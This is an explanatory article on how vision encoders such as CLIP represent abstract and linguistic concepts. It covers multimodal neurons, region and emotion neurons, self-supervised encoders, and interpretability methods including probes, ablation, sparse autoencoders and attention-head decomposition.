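# Linguistic and Abstract Concept Units in Vision Encoders

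## What is a concept unit in a vision encoder, and how is one found?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use to label the image, search for it or answer questions about it. One of the best known is the image encoder in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has a text encoder, and OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and their captions.

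The image encoder receives only pixels, yet Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in it that respond to the written name of a thing much as they respond to its picture. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and also to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The word "lemon" in black type has neither the colour nor the outline of a lemon, so the neuron tracks more than visual appearance.

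A unit is any internal part of a network whose activity researchers can measure and interpret. A concept unit responds to the same idea, such as a person, a place or an emotion, across images that look very different. A multimodal neuron is a neuron in the image encoder that responds to one concept in photographs, drawings and written words.

Concept units have a precedent in neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Of 993 units (single cells, or small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person, animal, object or landmark. Eight responded to an individual and to that individual's written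 name, but to no other name. The best known responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the letters of her name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against inferring one cell per concept, because some cells responded to two people and a session had time for only about ninety pictures. Later recordings support the basic finding. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 selective units responded to both a picture and the matching name. Researchers still dispute what the cells encode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject a recent proposal that some of them track visual similarity, partly because the study behind it showed each picture only once. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but visual similarity would not easily explain a response to a printed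 name.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because the text people write alongside pictures varies so widely. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its caption.

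The image encoder turns image *i* into a vector $u_i$, and the text encoder turns caption *j* into a vector $v_j$, both scaled to length one. Their cosine similarity, $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of *N* pairs the contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

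The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption *i*. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns along with its other parameters, sets how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities.

Take a batch of three, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$:

| | "our dog at the beach" | "new pizza place in town" | "the bridge at night" |
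|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a shopfront | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Photo of a bridge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Dividing by the temperature turns the dog's row into 3, 1, 1. The right caption gets probability $e^3/(e^3+e+e) = 0.79$, so the row's loss is $-\log 0.79 = 0.24$. The bridge photo's loss is also 0.24. The shopfront photo has a higher loss, 0.41, because its embedding is fairly close to the bridge caption's. The three rows average 0.30. The columns, which compare each caption with the images, give 0.24, 0.24 and 0.41. They also average 0.30, so the overall loss is 0.30. Giving every option equal probability would produce a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

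Now suppose the shop has a sign that says PIZZA, and the image encoder becomes sensitive to those letters, so that the shopfront's similarity to its own caption rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The loss drops to 0.23. Any use of the pixels that helps to find the right caption lowers the loss, and a legible word is often an excellent clue, so the encoder can learn to respond to text even though the formula has no term for reading. In the real training, each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

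Goh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the more abstract units. A text encoder tends to learn broad topics, so for the two encoders to match, either the text encoder must lose those topics or the image encoder must learn visual counterparts.

A model trained on the matching task can also classify images without further training. In this zero-shot classification, a user writes each possible label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embeds all the sentences, and picks the one closest to the embedding of the image. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Using the sentence template instead of bare labels raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Bare labels can also be ambiguous,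 as with "crane", since ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine. CLIP was weak at counting objects and at classifying satellite images.

In effect, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier, and each label becomes a direction in the same space as the image embeddings. Anything that moves an image's embedding towards "pizza" therefore raises the score for that label, whether it is melted cheese or the printed word "pizza".

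### Encoders that train without captions

To find out what captions contribute, researchers compare CLIP with self-supervised encoders, which learn from images alone. Two methods come up again and again.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a training method that uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. DINO cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image. The teacher processes only the large crops, the student processes all of them, and training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. A corner of a photograph shares few exact pixels with the whole, so this training favours features that stay similar across crops. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The outputs would also match if both networks gave the same output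 for every image, so DINO recentres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a masked autoencoder, or MAE, to reconstruct the missing parts of an image. The method divides each image into patches, hides 75% of them at random, and runs the encoder on the rest. A small second network, the decoder, then reconstructs the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. The method hides so many patches because, when only a few are missing, a network can fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. After training, the decoder is discarded.

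Neither method uses captions, but the training images can still contain words, such as those on signs and packaging. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) report that the two largest models of DINOv3, a successor to DINO, group written words by meaning. Training set size also complicates comparisons of off-the-shelf models, because the original CLIP trained on hundreds of times as many images as the original DINO. The families' training methods have also begun to mix. SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, adds self-distillation and masked prediction to its caption matching, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

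### Neurons, heads, directions and features

Many of these encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language models. The network cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and turns each into a vector. With patches of that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The network also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and collects information from all of it. CLIP projects the class token's final state, a single vector, into the shared space and compares it with captions.

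Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every other position and takes in information in proportion to those weights. The base-size vision transformer has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Caron and colleagues found heads in the last layer of DINO in which the class token attends to the main object in the picture, with weights that trace the object's outline.

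A neuron is a smaller unit. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, defines a neuron as a component that takes the vector at one position, applies its weights and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number. The "yellow" neuron is an example, although it comes from a version of CLIP with an older, convolutional design, which slides small filters across the image.

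Some concepts seem to have no neuron of their own. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, or in something more complicated. If the activations form a vector *x* and the pattern is *d*, the strength of the concept is the dot product $x \cdot d$.

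Gjølbye and colleagues constructed a direction for a written word, such as "tiger". They printed the word on 96 photographs that contained no text. On copies of the same photographs, they put a scrambled patch made from the same letters, in the same place and colour. They subtracted the embedding of each scrambled version from the embedding of the version with the word, and averaged the differences over the photographs. They then subtracted the average result for all the words in their vocabulary, which left the part of the embedding specific to "tiger". They built a separate direction from photographs of tigers, and the angle between the two directions indicates how similarly the encoder represents the word and the animal.

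A sparse feature is a direction $d_k$ from a learned dictionary. The dictionary is used to rewrite *x* as a sum $\sum_k a_k d_k$ in which nearly all the strengths $a_k$ are zero, so that a handful of entries describes each image. A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from a model that has already been trained, while *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training. One of its features, "British", responds to British currency, buildings and food in images, and mostly to names of cities in text.

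### What the tests can establish

*Calibrated concept profiles* splits any interpretation of a neuron into two choices that can each go wrong: which inputs to show the model, and which rule to use to turn the resulting activations into a statement about the neuron.

The quickest method is to run many images through the encoder and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron this way. But these images show only the extreme cases, and a unit can behave differently at ordinary strengths. Goh and colleagues checked this by sampling images from the whole range of activation and having a person sort them into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. They labelled more than 400 images for a neuron tied to East Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium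 activations, which are far more common, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

Even this labelling measures only precision, not recall. It can show that most images that activate the neuron at a given strength contain flags, but not how many images of flags barely activate it. Measuring recall requires collecting examples of the category and recording the neuron's response to each. Goh and colleagues did this for one neuron with photographs of named people, though they acknowledged that an image search may not return a representative sample.

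Some units also don't fit a single label. In a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 6%.

Feature visualisation needs no image collection. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an artificial image, step by step, to increase the unit's activation. The method can produce vivid images, but it tends to fail on units with several facets. For example, a neuron for grocery shops responds to both interiors and exteriors, and the algorithm either draws an incoherent blend or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues worked around this by steering the image towards a theme such as faces or text, but this requires the researcher to decide in advance what sort of thing to look for. They also had trouble making feature visualisation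 work on the largest CLIP models.

Rendered text, meaning words drawn as pixels, is the most direct test of whether a unit responds to writing. The test needs controls because all images of black type on white look alike. Goh and colleagues found one pair of words whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly due to the shared background, before they subtracted the average over many words. Spelling is another confound. One CLIP neuron responds to "-ing", and it generally activates more for strings that are fewer letters away from that ending.

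A linear probe tests what information a set of activations holds. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a simple classifier on its activations, and measure the classifier's accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP and a DINO on the same 10 million images and probed both. The two scored nearly the same on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 66.4%, but CLIP scored 74.7% at telling car models apart and DINO only 54.1%. A low score does not prove that an encoder learned little. One of He and colleagues' MAE encoders scored 73.5% under a linear probe and 84.9% after they fine-tuned its own weights on the task. A probe can also score well by using information that the model itself does not use.

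Top images, hand-labelling and probes show only correlation. A photograph of a flag may also contain a crowd and a stadium, and any of the three could be activating the unit. Feature visualisation and rendered words with matched controls establish what causes the unit's activity, because the researcher changes the input and observes the response. They do not establish whether that activity affects the model's output.

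To test whether a unit contributes to a task, researchers have to change the unit's activation. In ablation, they set it to zero or to its average value and run the model again. If the model gets worse at matching written words but keeps its other abilities, the unit was contributing to that task. Goh and colleagues tried the reverse for emotions. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron most closely tied to an emotion word, and confirmed that the image matched that word better.

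These interventions give the best evidence of cause, but they also have limits. If ablating a unit changes nothing, other units may carry the same information. An ablation that greatly harms performance may have pushed the later layers into a state that never arises in normal use, which is a reason to set the unit to its average value rather than to zero. Raising a neuron's activation on a blank image shows that the neuron can change the output, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs.

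## Which abstract concepts do single neurons in CLIP respond to?

Goh and colleagues mostly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They concentrated on its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons and comes just before the encoder pools its activations into an embedding. To get a first idea of what a neuron responds to, they combined the images that activated it most, feature visualisation, and English words rendered as images.

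The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share could be between 64% and 88%, or roughly 1,600 to 2,250 neurons. The researchers also decided what counted as interpretable. They sorted a selection of neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand, which identifies kinds of neuron that exist but doesn't measure how common each kind is.

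Multimodal neurons appeared in every size of CLIP model examined. Similar neurons also appeared in an early version trained to predict the words of a caption in order, so they do not seem to depend on CLIP's loss for matching images with captions.

### The neuron families

| Family | What its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| People | One public or historical figure. The Jesus neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and the written name. |
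| Fictional universes | Characters and ideas from one fictional world, such as Star Wars |
| Regions | A part of the world, from a hemisphere down to a single city |
| Emotions | Faces, body language and words that express a feeling |
| Art styles | The way someone drew, rendered or photographed the image |
| Time | Clues to a season, a day, a month, a year or a whole era |
| Counting | Repeated people or things, with some sensitivity to how many there are |
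| Brands | The identity of one company or product |
| Religions and holidays | Symbols, buildings and texts of a religion, or the name and decorations of a holiday |
| Personal traits | Age, gender, or a facial feature such as a moustache |
| Abstract ideas | A theme with no fixed appearance. The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". |

CLIP is weak at counting objects even though it has counting neurons, so having a neuron for a concept does not guarantee that the model is good at the corresponding task.

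Many of these neurons also respond, more weakly, to things people associate with their main subject. The Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, the morning neuron to breakfast, and the Hitler neuron to German food. A few neurons in the same layer, such as the one for "-ing", respond to spelling instead of meaning.

### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. The other people who have their own neuron vary between models. Whether a person has one seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data, which dates from 2019, and on how strongly people react to them online. CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with a combination of neurons instead.

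The Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. To test how selective it is, the team collected about 650 images that covered its full range of activation, and Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled them blind, as with the East Africa neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

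A value thirty standard deviations from the mean would practically never occur in a bell curve. Neuron activations have much thicker tails, but images that activate the neuron this strongly are still rare, so the team had to run millions of images through the model to find enough of them. The 90% figure therefore describes the neuron only at its most active.

To study the middle of the neuron's activation range, the researchers searched Google Images for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". They used the same wording for each person to keep the settings similar, and removed pictures that did not show the person's face clearly. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The weaker response helps CLIP represent Pence. The researchers describe the neuron as covering a landscape of associated people in which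 Trump is the highest peak.

The brain cells that inspired the comparison behave similarly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the first "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found a neuron for *Friends* that responds to Aniston, but they did not find one for Aniston herself.

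The Trump neuron also has strong negative activations, for instance to Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team collected twenty more from an image search. Those gave activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, with the lowest values for specific symbols such as the rainbow flag. The next step in the network, a ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero, so a rainbow flag and a picture that falls just below zero both become zero. The strength of the negative response therefore cannot affect the match with a caption, which is a reason to doubt that the neuron represents Trump's political opposites.

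### Region neurons

Geography helps match images with captions, since a picture of a blizzard is more likely to come from Canada and a picture of a jar of Vegemite from Australia. Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife, well-known people, and faces of the most common ethnicity. Many respond to the right part of a world map even when the map has no labels. Distinctive coastlines, such as Australia's Gulf of Carpentaria, seem to matter most here.

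The regions vary greatly in size. One neuron covers the Northern Hemisphere and responds to bears, moose, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map, while another covers only the West Coast of the United States. A neuron for a large region often does not respond when a neuron for a smaller one applies. The general United States neuron, for example, mostly does not respond to the names of American cities. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, and a Europe neuron seemed to take its place. They suspect that regions that obviously belong to a larger group are less likely to have a neuron in every model.

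To estimate how many neurons are regional, the researchers looked at the five written words that activated each neuron most. In 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five were explicitly geographic (place names, nationalities or currencies). This count misses neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany, so they grouped neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated the regional share of each group. They estimated that about 4% of the layer, or around 100 neurons, is regional under a fairly strict definition, and up to 8% under a loose one.

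The loose definition includes neurons that mainly respond to something else. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map, and a cold neuron responds to the Arctic. A faint response to part of one map could be an accident, so the team advises checking responses to several maps and to the written names of places in the region.

Some of these neurons encode facts that the researchers did not know. Feature visualisation of the South Africa neuron produced an image containing the letters "Imbewu", which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama. RN50x4 has separate neurons for three parts of Africa, but only about 4% of its regional neurons are for the continent, which has 20% of the world's land and 15% of its population.

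The labels on these neurons can be less precise than they sound. Goh and colleagues call one of the three the East Africa neuron, but the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa. Its medium activations mostly depend on ethnicity, so "East Africa" is at best a rough summary of what it responds to.

### How neurons combine

English has far more words for emotions than RN50x4 has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match many of those words to pictures. To see how, Goh and colleagues simplified the last steps of the model. The encoder pools the neurons' activations over the image, giving some positions more weight than others, and then applies fixed linear maps to reach the shared space. If the differences between positions are ignored, the score for an image and a text becomes

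$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x^{\top} W\, t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here *x* lists the neurons' activations, *t* is the text embedding, and *W* is a matrix that is the same for every image and text. The numerator is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in *x* for a fixed text and linear in *t* for a fixed image. For a given text, $Wt$ contains one weight per neuron.

Suppose that "bored" puts a weight of 0.5 on a neuron for relaxation and 0.4 on a neuron for grumpiness (the numbers are invented). A picture that activates these neurons at 2 and 3, respectively, gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 from the pair, before dividing by the lengths. A picture of a face that is just as grumpy but not at all relaxed gets 1.2.

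The team computed such weights for a long list of emotion words, using sentences like "I am feeling jealous". They then looked for the few neurons that best distinguished the words. "Jealous" was success plus grumpy, "bored" was relaxed plus grumpy, "intimate" was soft smile plus heart minus sick, and "inquisitive" was question mark plus shock. Some sums include neurons for objects, such as lightning for "powerful" and painting for "creative". The sum for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

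A neuron labelled "mental illness" contributes to the sums for "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and seems to separate healthy from unhealthy versions of a feeling. It responds most to words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad or stressed faces and to images of drugs.

The sums look simpler than the underlying weights because the researchers removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters and chose their own names for the rest. Their blank-image test covered only the neuron with the most weight in each sum. For jealousy, the test therefore supports either "grumpy" or "success", whichever has more weight, but it does not show that the two neurons work together when CLIP processes a photograph of a jealous person.

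A broader pattern across all the words is harder to attribute to selective cleaning. Compressing the full set of weights into two factors roughly reproduced the two axes that psychologists often use for mood, pleasantness and arousal. Using seven factors nearly reproduced a standard list of basic emotions, but with a group of words about affection in place of disgust. This structure probably comes from how people write about feelings, since CLIP learned from captions and had no access to anyone's mental state.

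The team also used the formula in reverse, searching for the text that would produce the highest score for a given neuron. The results are mostly gibberish but contain some revealing words. For a jail neuron, which contributes to the emotion "persecuted", the search produced strings containing "inmate" and "corrections". The published examples were hand-picked.

Small combinations of neurons can often identify ordinary objects too. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using only about three neurons per category. The right category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is poor for a modern classifier but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing, so a few neurons carry a lot of information about each category.

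The classifier repeatedly used broad neurons. A bird neuron counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron for violins and banjos. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the neurons roughly follow that hierarchy although CLIP was never given it. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" suggests that such hierarchies may be a general feature of learning systems. A simpler explanation is that "bird" appears in captions more often than "oystercatcher". Other neurons group categories that WordNet separates, such as one that responds to water-related categories.

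### Topics and conjoined neurons

Neuroscientists call the human cells "concept cells", but Goh and colleagues worry that the term "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into CLIP. They prefer to think of these neurons as a visual version of the topic features in language models, which respond to words that tend to occur in the same discussions. This would explain why the Trump neuron also responds to Pence and the morning neuron to breakfast. A neuron that stood for exactly one person or one time of day should not respond to such related things.

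The topic reading also makes it less puzzling that CLIP has no neuron for some things it recognises, such as San Francisco. OpenAI reports that CLIP sometimes identified both the city and the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks, in employees' personal photographs. The researchers tried to break San Francisco down into neurons for ideas like "California" and "city", without success. The evidence that CLIP recognises the city is anecdotal, but the failed search shows that a list of neurons does not cover everything the model can represent.

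Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different subjects. In most networks, these subjects have no visible connection. Goh and colleagues mention a neuron in an older image classifier that responds to both cars and cat heads. Feature visualisation of this neuron produced a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as chrome and car bodywork. This counts against an explanation they considered, that the neuron might respond to one shared shape, perhaps because headlights resemble eyes.

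When a CLIP neuron responds to several different subjects, their names often share letters. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The paper calls these neurons "conjoined". They also respond to pictures of each subject, even though the pictures have nothing in common except the spelling of their subjects' names. The angel neuron may be a related case, since it also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map.

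The paper suggests several possible causes. Early in training, the encoder may have been unable to tell "Philip" from "Philippines", and the neuron may have kept both meanings afterwards. The words may still be hard to tell apart in some conditions, such as very large type. It may also be efficient to store subjects together if they already share a visual feature. Coincidence is possible too, because each subject has so many aspects that some overlap is likely. The paper doesn't test these explanations, but the first could be checked by examining the neuron at different stages of training.

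### Tests on other CLIP models

Many newer CLIP models are vision transformers, so it matters whether they have the same kinds of neuron. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, applied feature visualisation to CLIP transformers and to transformers trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. In CLIP they found a neuron for morbidity, which responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and one for music, which responds to boomboxes, speakers and a performer. Others seem to match phrases in captions, such as "from above" or "before and after". They saw no such neurons in the ImageNet classifiers. This supports the existence of abstract neurons beyond RN50x4, although the researchers looked only at the strongest responses. They also did not report testing written words, so the neurons may be abstract without being multimodal.

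Region units also reappear as features in a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a CLIP transformer. One feature responds to the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. They found these features by checking which were most active on example pictures, so the result shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

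The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not show what it responds to in general. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP transformer, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In both CLIP models, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, which fits the original study's choice of the last layer.

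When the researchers took the two new images from the 99th percentile of activation, making them slightly less extreme, accuracy dropped sharply for both retested models, including the CLIP ResNet-50. People could recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without understanding how it responds to others. The test may underestimate how interpretable the most abstract neurons are, because its images came from ImageNet, whose object photographs would offer few clues that a neuron responds to a politician or a mood.

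In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each neuron of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the output changed for 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. By this measure, a label based on a neuron's top images describes only a small part of its effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, a change of subject much like that of the Ghana neuron.

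The evidence from CLIP itself is more mixed. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a CLIP transformer, where a neuron has almost no direct effect on the embedding. It changes the vector at its own position, and later attention heads carry the change to the class token. The effect of neuron *n* on the embedding of image *I* by this route is

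$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i\, a_i^{h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{h} w_n\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position *i*, and $a_i^h$ is the attention that the class token pays to that position in head *h*. The second bracket does not depend on the image. It contains the vector $w_n$ that the neuron adds, the matrix $W^h$ through which the head passes it on, and the projection *P* into the shared space.

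Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. On all the other images, replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's influence is spread widely, but the two studies used different models and measures. Oikarinen and Weng added up every change in output, however small, so thousands of negligible changes could make up a large share of the total. For CLIP, then, it may be reasonable to concentrate on the small set of images on which a neuron has the largest effect.

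Neurons in CLIP often did not fit a single label. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each neuron's effect by one direction in the shared space and wrote that direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. For one neuron, the texts included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which seem to share the topic of winter. Another neuron combined stretch limousines and yachts with pinstriped suits and the folds in a bullmastiff's neck. The researchers used such overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassified, by adding things that share neurons with the wrong label.

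They also found that many neurons encode the same concept. Together with the mixed lists, this means that there is no general one-to-one correspondence between neurons and concepts in a transformer.

Two comparisons suggest that sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than raw neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated both without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features easier to interpret at every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it. In a large CLIP transformer, the best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best feature of a sparse autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

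That gap probably overstates the problem with neurons. The original units in this comparison are coordinates of the vectors passed between layers, whereas RN50x4's neurons come after a nonlinear step. Ghiasi and colleagues could not get clear visualisations from similarly compact transformer components, but did from the neurons inside the layers. The score also favours sparse units because it rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1. An ordinary image then gets a middling weight from a coordinate that varies evenly around zero, which pulls the coordinate's score towards the average similarity of unrelated pictures.

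Newer work suggests that interpretable neurons form a distinct minority. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta neurons", whose activation patterns match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. They looked for these neurons in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, by running 50,000 generated images through it and comparing its neurons with those of the image generator. They then had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the share of Rosetta neurons that passed this test rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell.

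The number of Rosetta neurons rises roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. This may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues, who picked units at random, found that larger models were no easier to interpret. The judge also accepted stripes or glossy surfaces as a single feature, so Dravid and colleagues measured how consistent the neurons are, not how many respond to concepts as abstract as a person or a mood.

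## Are such concepts held in neurons, attention heads or directions?

In a vision transformer, neurons and attention heads in every layer add their results to a running vector at each position. The model has no equivalent of the late convolutional layer in which Goh and colleagues found their neurons, and many of its neurons respond to a mixture of subjects. Researchers therefore began to look for concepts in whole attention heads and in directions that combine many neurons.

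### An embedding is a sum

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. The class token's final vector is therefore its starting value plus all the updates, and the fixed matrix *P* that projects it into the shared space can act on each term separately. Before rescaling to length one, the embedding of image *I* is

$$e(I) = e_0 + \sum_{h} c_h(I) + \sum_{l} m_l(I), \qquad c_h(I) = \sum_{i} a_i^{h}\, P\, W^{h} z_i$$

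Here $e_0$ comes from the class token's starting value, $c_h$ is the contribution of head *h*, and $m_l$ is the combined contribution of the neurons in layer *l*. The second formula splits a head's contribution by position. In it, $z_i$ is the vector at position *i*, and the attention $a_i^h$ and the head's matrix $W^h$ are the same as in the previous section. For any one image, the normalisation step before the projection only scales and shifts the terms.

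Each $c_h$ is a vector in the space that images share with captions, so researchers can compare a single head's contribution with text. In a simple example with invented numbers, the image is a photograph of a red bus in London, and the shared space has only two dimensions, one for "red" and one for "London".

| Contribution from | Red | London |
|---|---|---|
| Location head | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Colour head | 0.6 | 0.0 |
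| Counting head | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Whole embedding | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The embedding has length 1.13, so its cosine similarity to each word is 0.8/1.13 = 0.71. The location head supplies most of the match with "London". If a researcher replaces its contribution with its average over many photographs, say (0.1, 0.2), the embedding becomes (0.8, 0.3), with length 0.85. The similarity to "London" falls to 0.35, while the similarity to "red" rises to 0.94 because the red coordinate is unchanged and the embedding is shorter.

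### What the heads contribute

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this sum to three OpenCLIP transformers. When they replaced the direct contributions of all neurons with their averages, ImageNet accuracy dropped by only one to three percentage points. Doing the same for all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. In the large model, those last four layers contain 64 heads, which directly contribute most of the embedding. The earlier layers still matter because they produce the vectors that the late heads use as input.

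To label each head, the researchers wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with the head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT generated. It picks the description along which the contributions vary most from image to image, subtracts that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, and repeats. Some heads in the large model produced consistent lists:

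| Apparent role | Examples of top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Place | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Number | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Texture | "Artwork with pointillism technique", "Image with quilted fabric patterns" |

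Another head's top descriptions were all single letters. These heads cover broader concepts than the region neurons in RN50x4. One head deals with place in general, and directions within its output represent particular places, such as Arizona or Cyprus. "Head" and "direction" are therefore compatible answers for this kind of concept.

Each head's contribution is also a sum over positions, so the researchers could map which parts of an image produced it. In one photograph, the contribution of a head for places pointed towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the Eiffel Tower were responsible.

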